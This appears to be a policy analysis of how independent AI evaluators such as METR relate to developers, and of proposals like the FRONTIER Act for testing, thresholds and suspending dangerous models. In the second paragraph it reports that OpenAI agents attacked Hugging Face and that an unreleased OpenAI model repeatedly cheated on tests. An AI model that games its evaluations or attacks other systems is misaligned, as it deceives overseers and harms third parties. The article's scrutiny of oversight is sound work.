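Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also relies on for its own research and engineering. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator, which include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR's use of free models makes it doubtful that it meets the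 criterion on dependence. However, METR does not share its embedded team's work with colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

The best evidence of an evaluator's independence is a finding that its host would rather not see published. The report on acceleration is ambiguous evidence because it supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, and investors about to be offered Anthropic's shares may have liked reading that its models were improving so quickly. Better evidence came in November, when METR said in a separate review that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR has also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on tests.

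These findings count against the idea that METR simply says what developers want to hear. They do not show how METR would behave if a developer threatened to end its access, and a sceptic could still say that its staff and donors share Anthropic's outlook. If researchers with different funders examined the same unredacted data and reached similar conclusions, METR's connections would matter much less.

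Independent findings are useful only if somebody acts on them. Five days after the November report, Anthropic said in a share sale filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic made this decision itself, though METR may have influenced it.

### Who writes the test

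Under Hassabis's proposal, the standards body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the developers. It would "eventually" write its own secret tests, which companies could not train their models to pass, but the proposal sets no date for this. Some consultation makes sense because the developers know the models best, but a company that has helped write a test also knows its weaknesses. Tech Trenches suggests that the body should have independent tests from the start, which would require it to hire enough experts before it opened.

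Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier proposes its own methods, and the Commerce Department must approve them. The Act defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a "defeasible" account of the public interest, as Carpenter and Moss require, but a developer could use it to justify large risks. If a model's expected benefits were $200 billion, a 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would be acceptable, because the expected loss would be $100 billion. Much of the evidence about the benefits would come from the company that wanted to sell the model.

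Someone also has to decide which models need testing. Tech Trenches warns that large developers might let the threshold for a frontier model fall in practice until it covered their smaller rivals. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Much smaller companies would therefore be able to reach a fixed level of ability within a few years.

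The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem but creates the opposite one. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials may raise that figure but not lower it. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, in three years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with one twenty-seventh as many operations, without being covered by the act. The spending tiers leave another gap because a developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending limits. A company that had spent $20 billion but had not yet sold anything would need neither an audit nor a verifier. Both gaps spare newcomers needless costs but could leave the public exposed to a dangerous model from one of them.

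### Who can stop a release

Embedded evaluators can warn the public but cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. Hassabis proposes that developers share models with a new oversight body up to 30 days before release, and they could later have to pass its assessment to enter the US market. If a model would earn $10 billion a year, as in the earlier example, a 30-day delay would cost its developer about $820 million.

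According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the FRONTIER Act requires a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, and can renew the 90-day suspension only with fresh evidence. The developer can demand a rapid hearing and go to court.

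Disobeying such an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The model in the example would earn about $27 million a day, so a single fine would not deter the company. But wilful violations would also be crimes, and executives would find it harder to treat criminal charges as a business expense.

Anthropic's draft would give the final decision to a judge, who is harder to pressure than a cabinet member. That would help if the government wanted to block a model for a bad reason, but not if a captured Commerce Department failed to act, since the judge could not halt a model until the department asked. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because a verifier can refer a danger to the Secretary but cannot make the Secretary respond. Either bill would be harder to capture if a state attorney general could also ask a court for an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act already lets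 attorneys general who opt in enforce its reporting and verification rules.

A cabinet-level agency like the one Sanders proposes could have its own experts, tests and licensing powers, and no developer would choose or pay its evaluators. But it would depend on Congress for its budget. The president could also dismiss its head, so a developer with allies in the White House might not need to influence the agency itself. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms would once have been the usual safeguard against this, but the president's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 makes that protection look less secure.

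### The shortage of independent staff

Evaluators will come from a small group of specialists, whoever employs them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US government's AI Safety Institute before it became CAISI, later joined Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest, but a strict ban on past or future industry jobs might leave verifiers with too few people who understand the models.

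METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even though it has the money. If the FRONTIER Act passed, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department would compete with METR for the same people, as would the developers, who can usually pay more.
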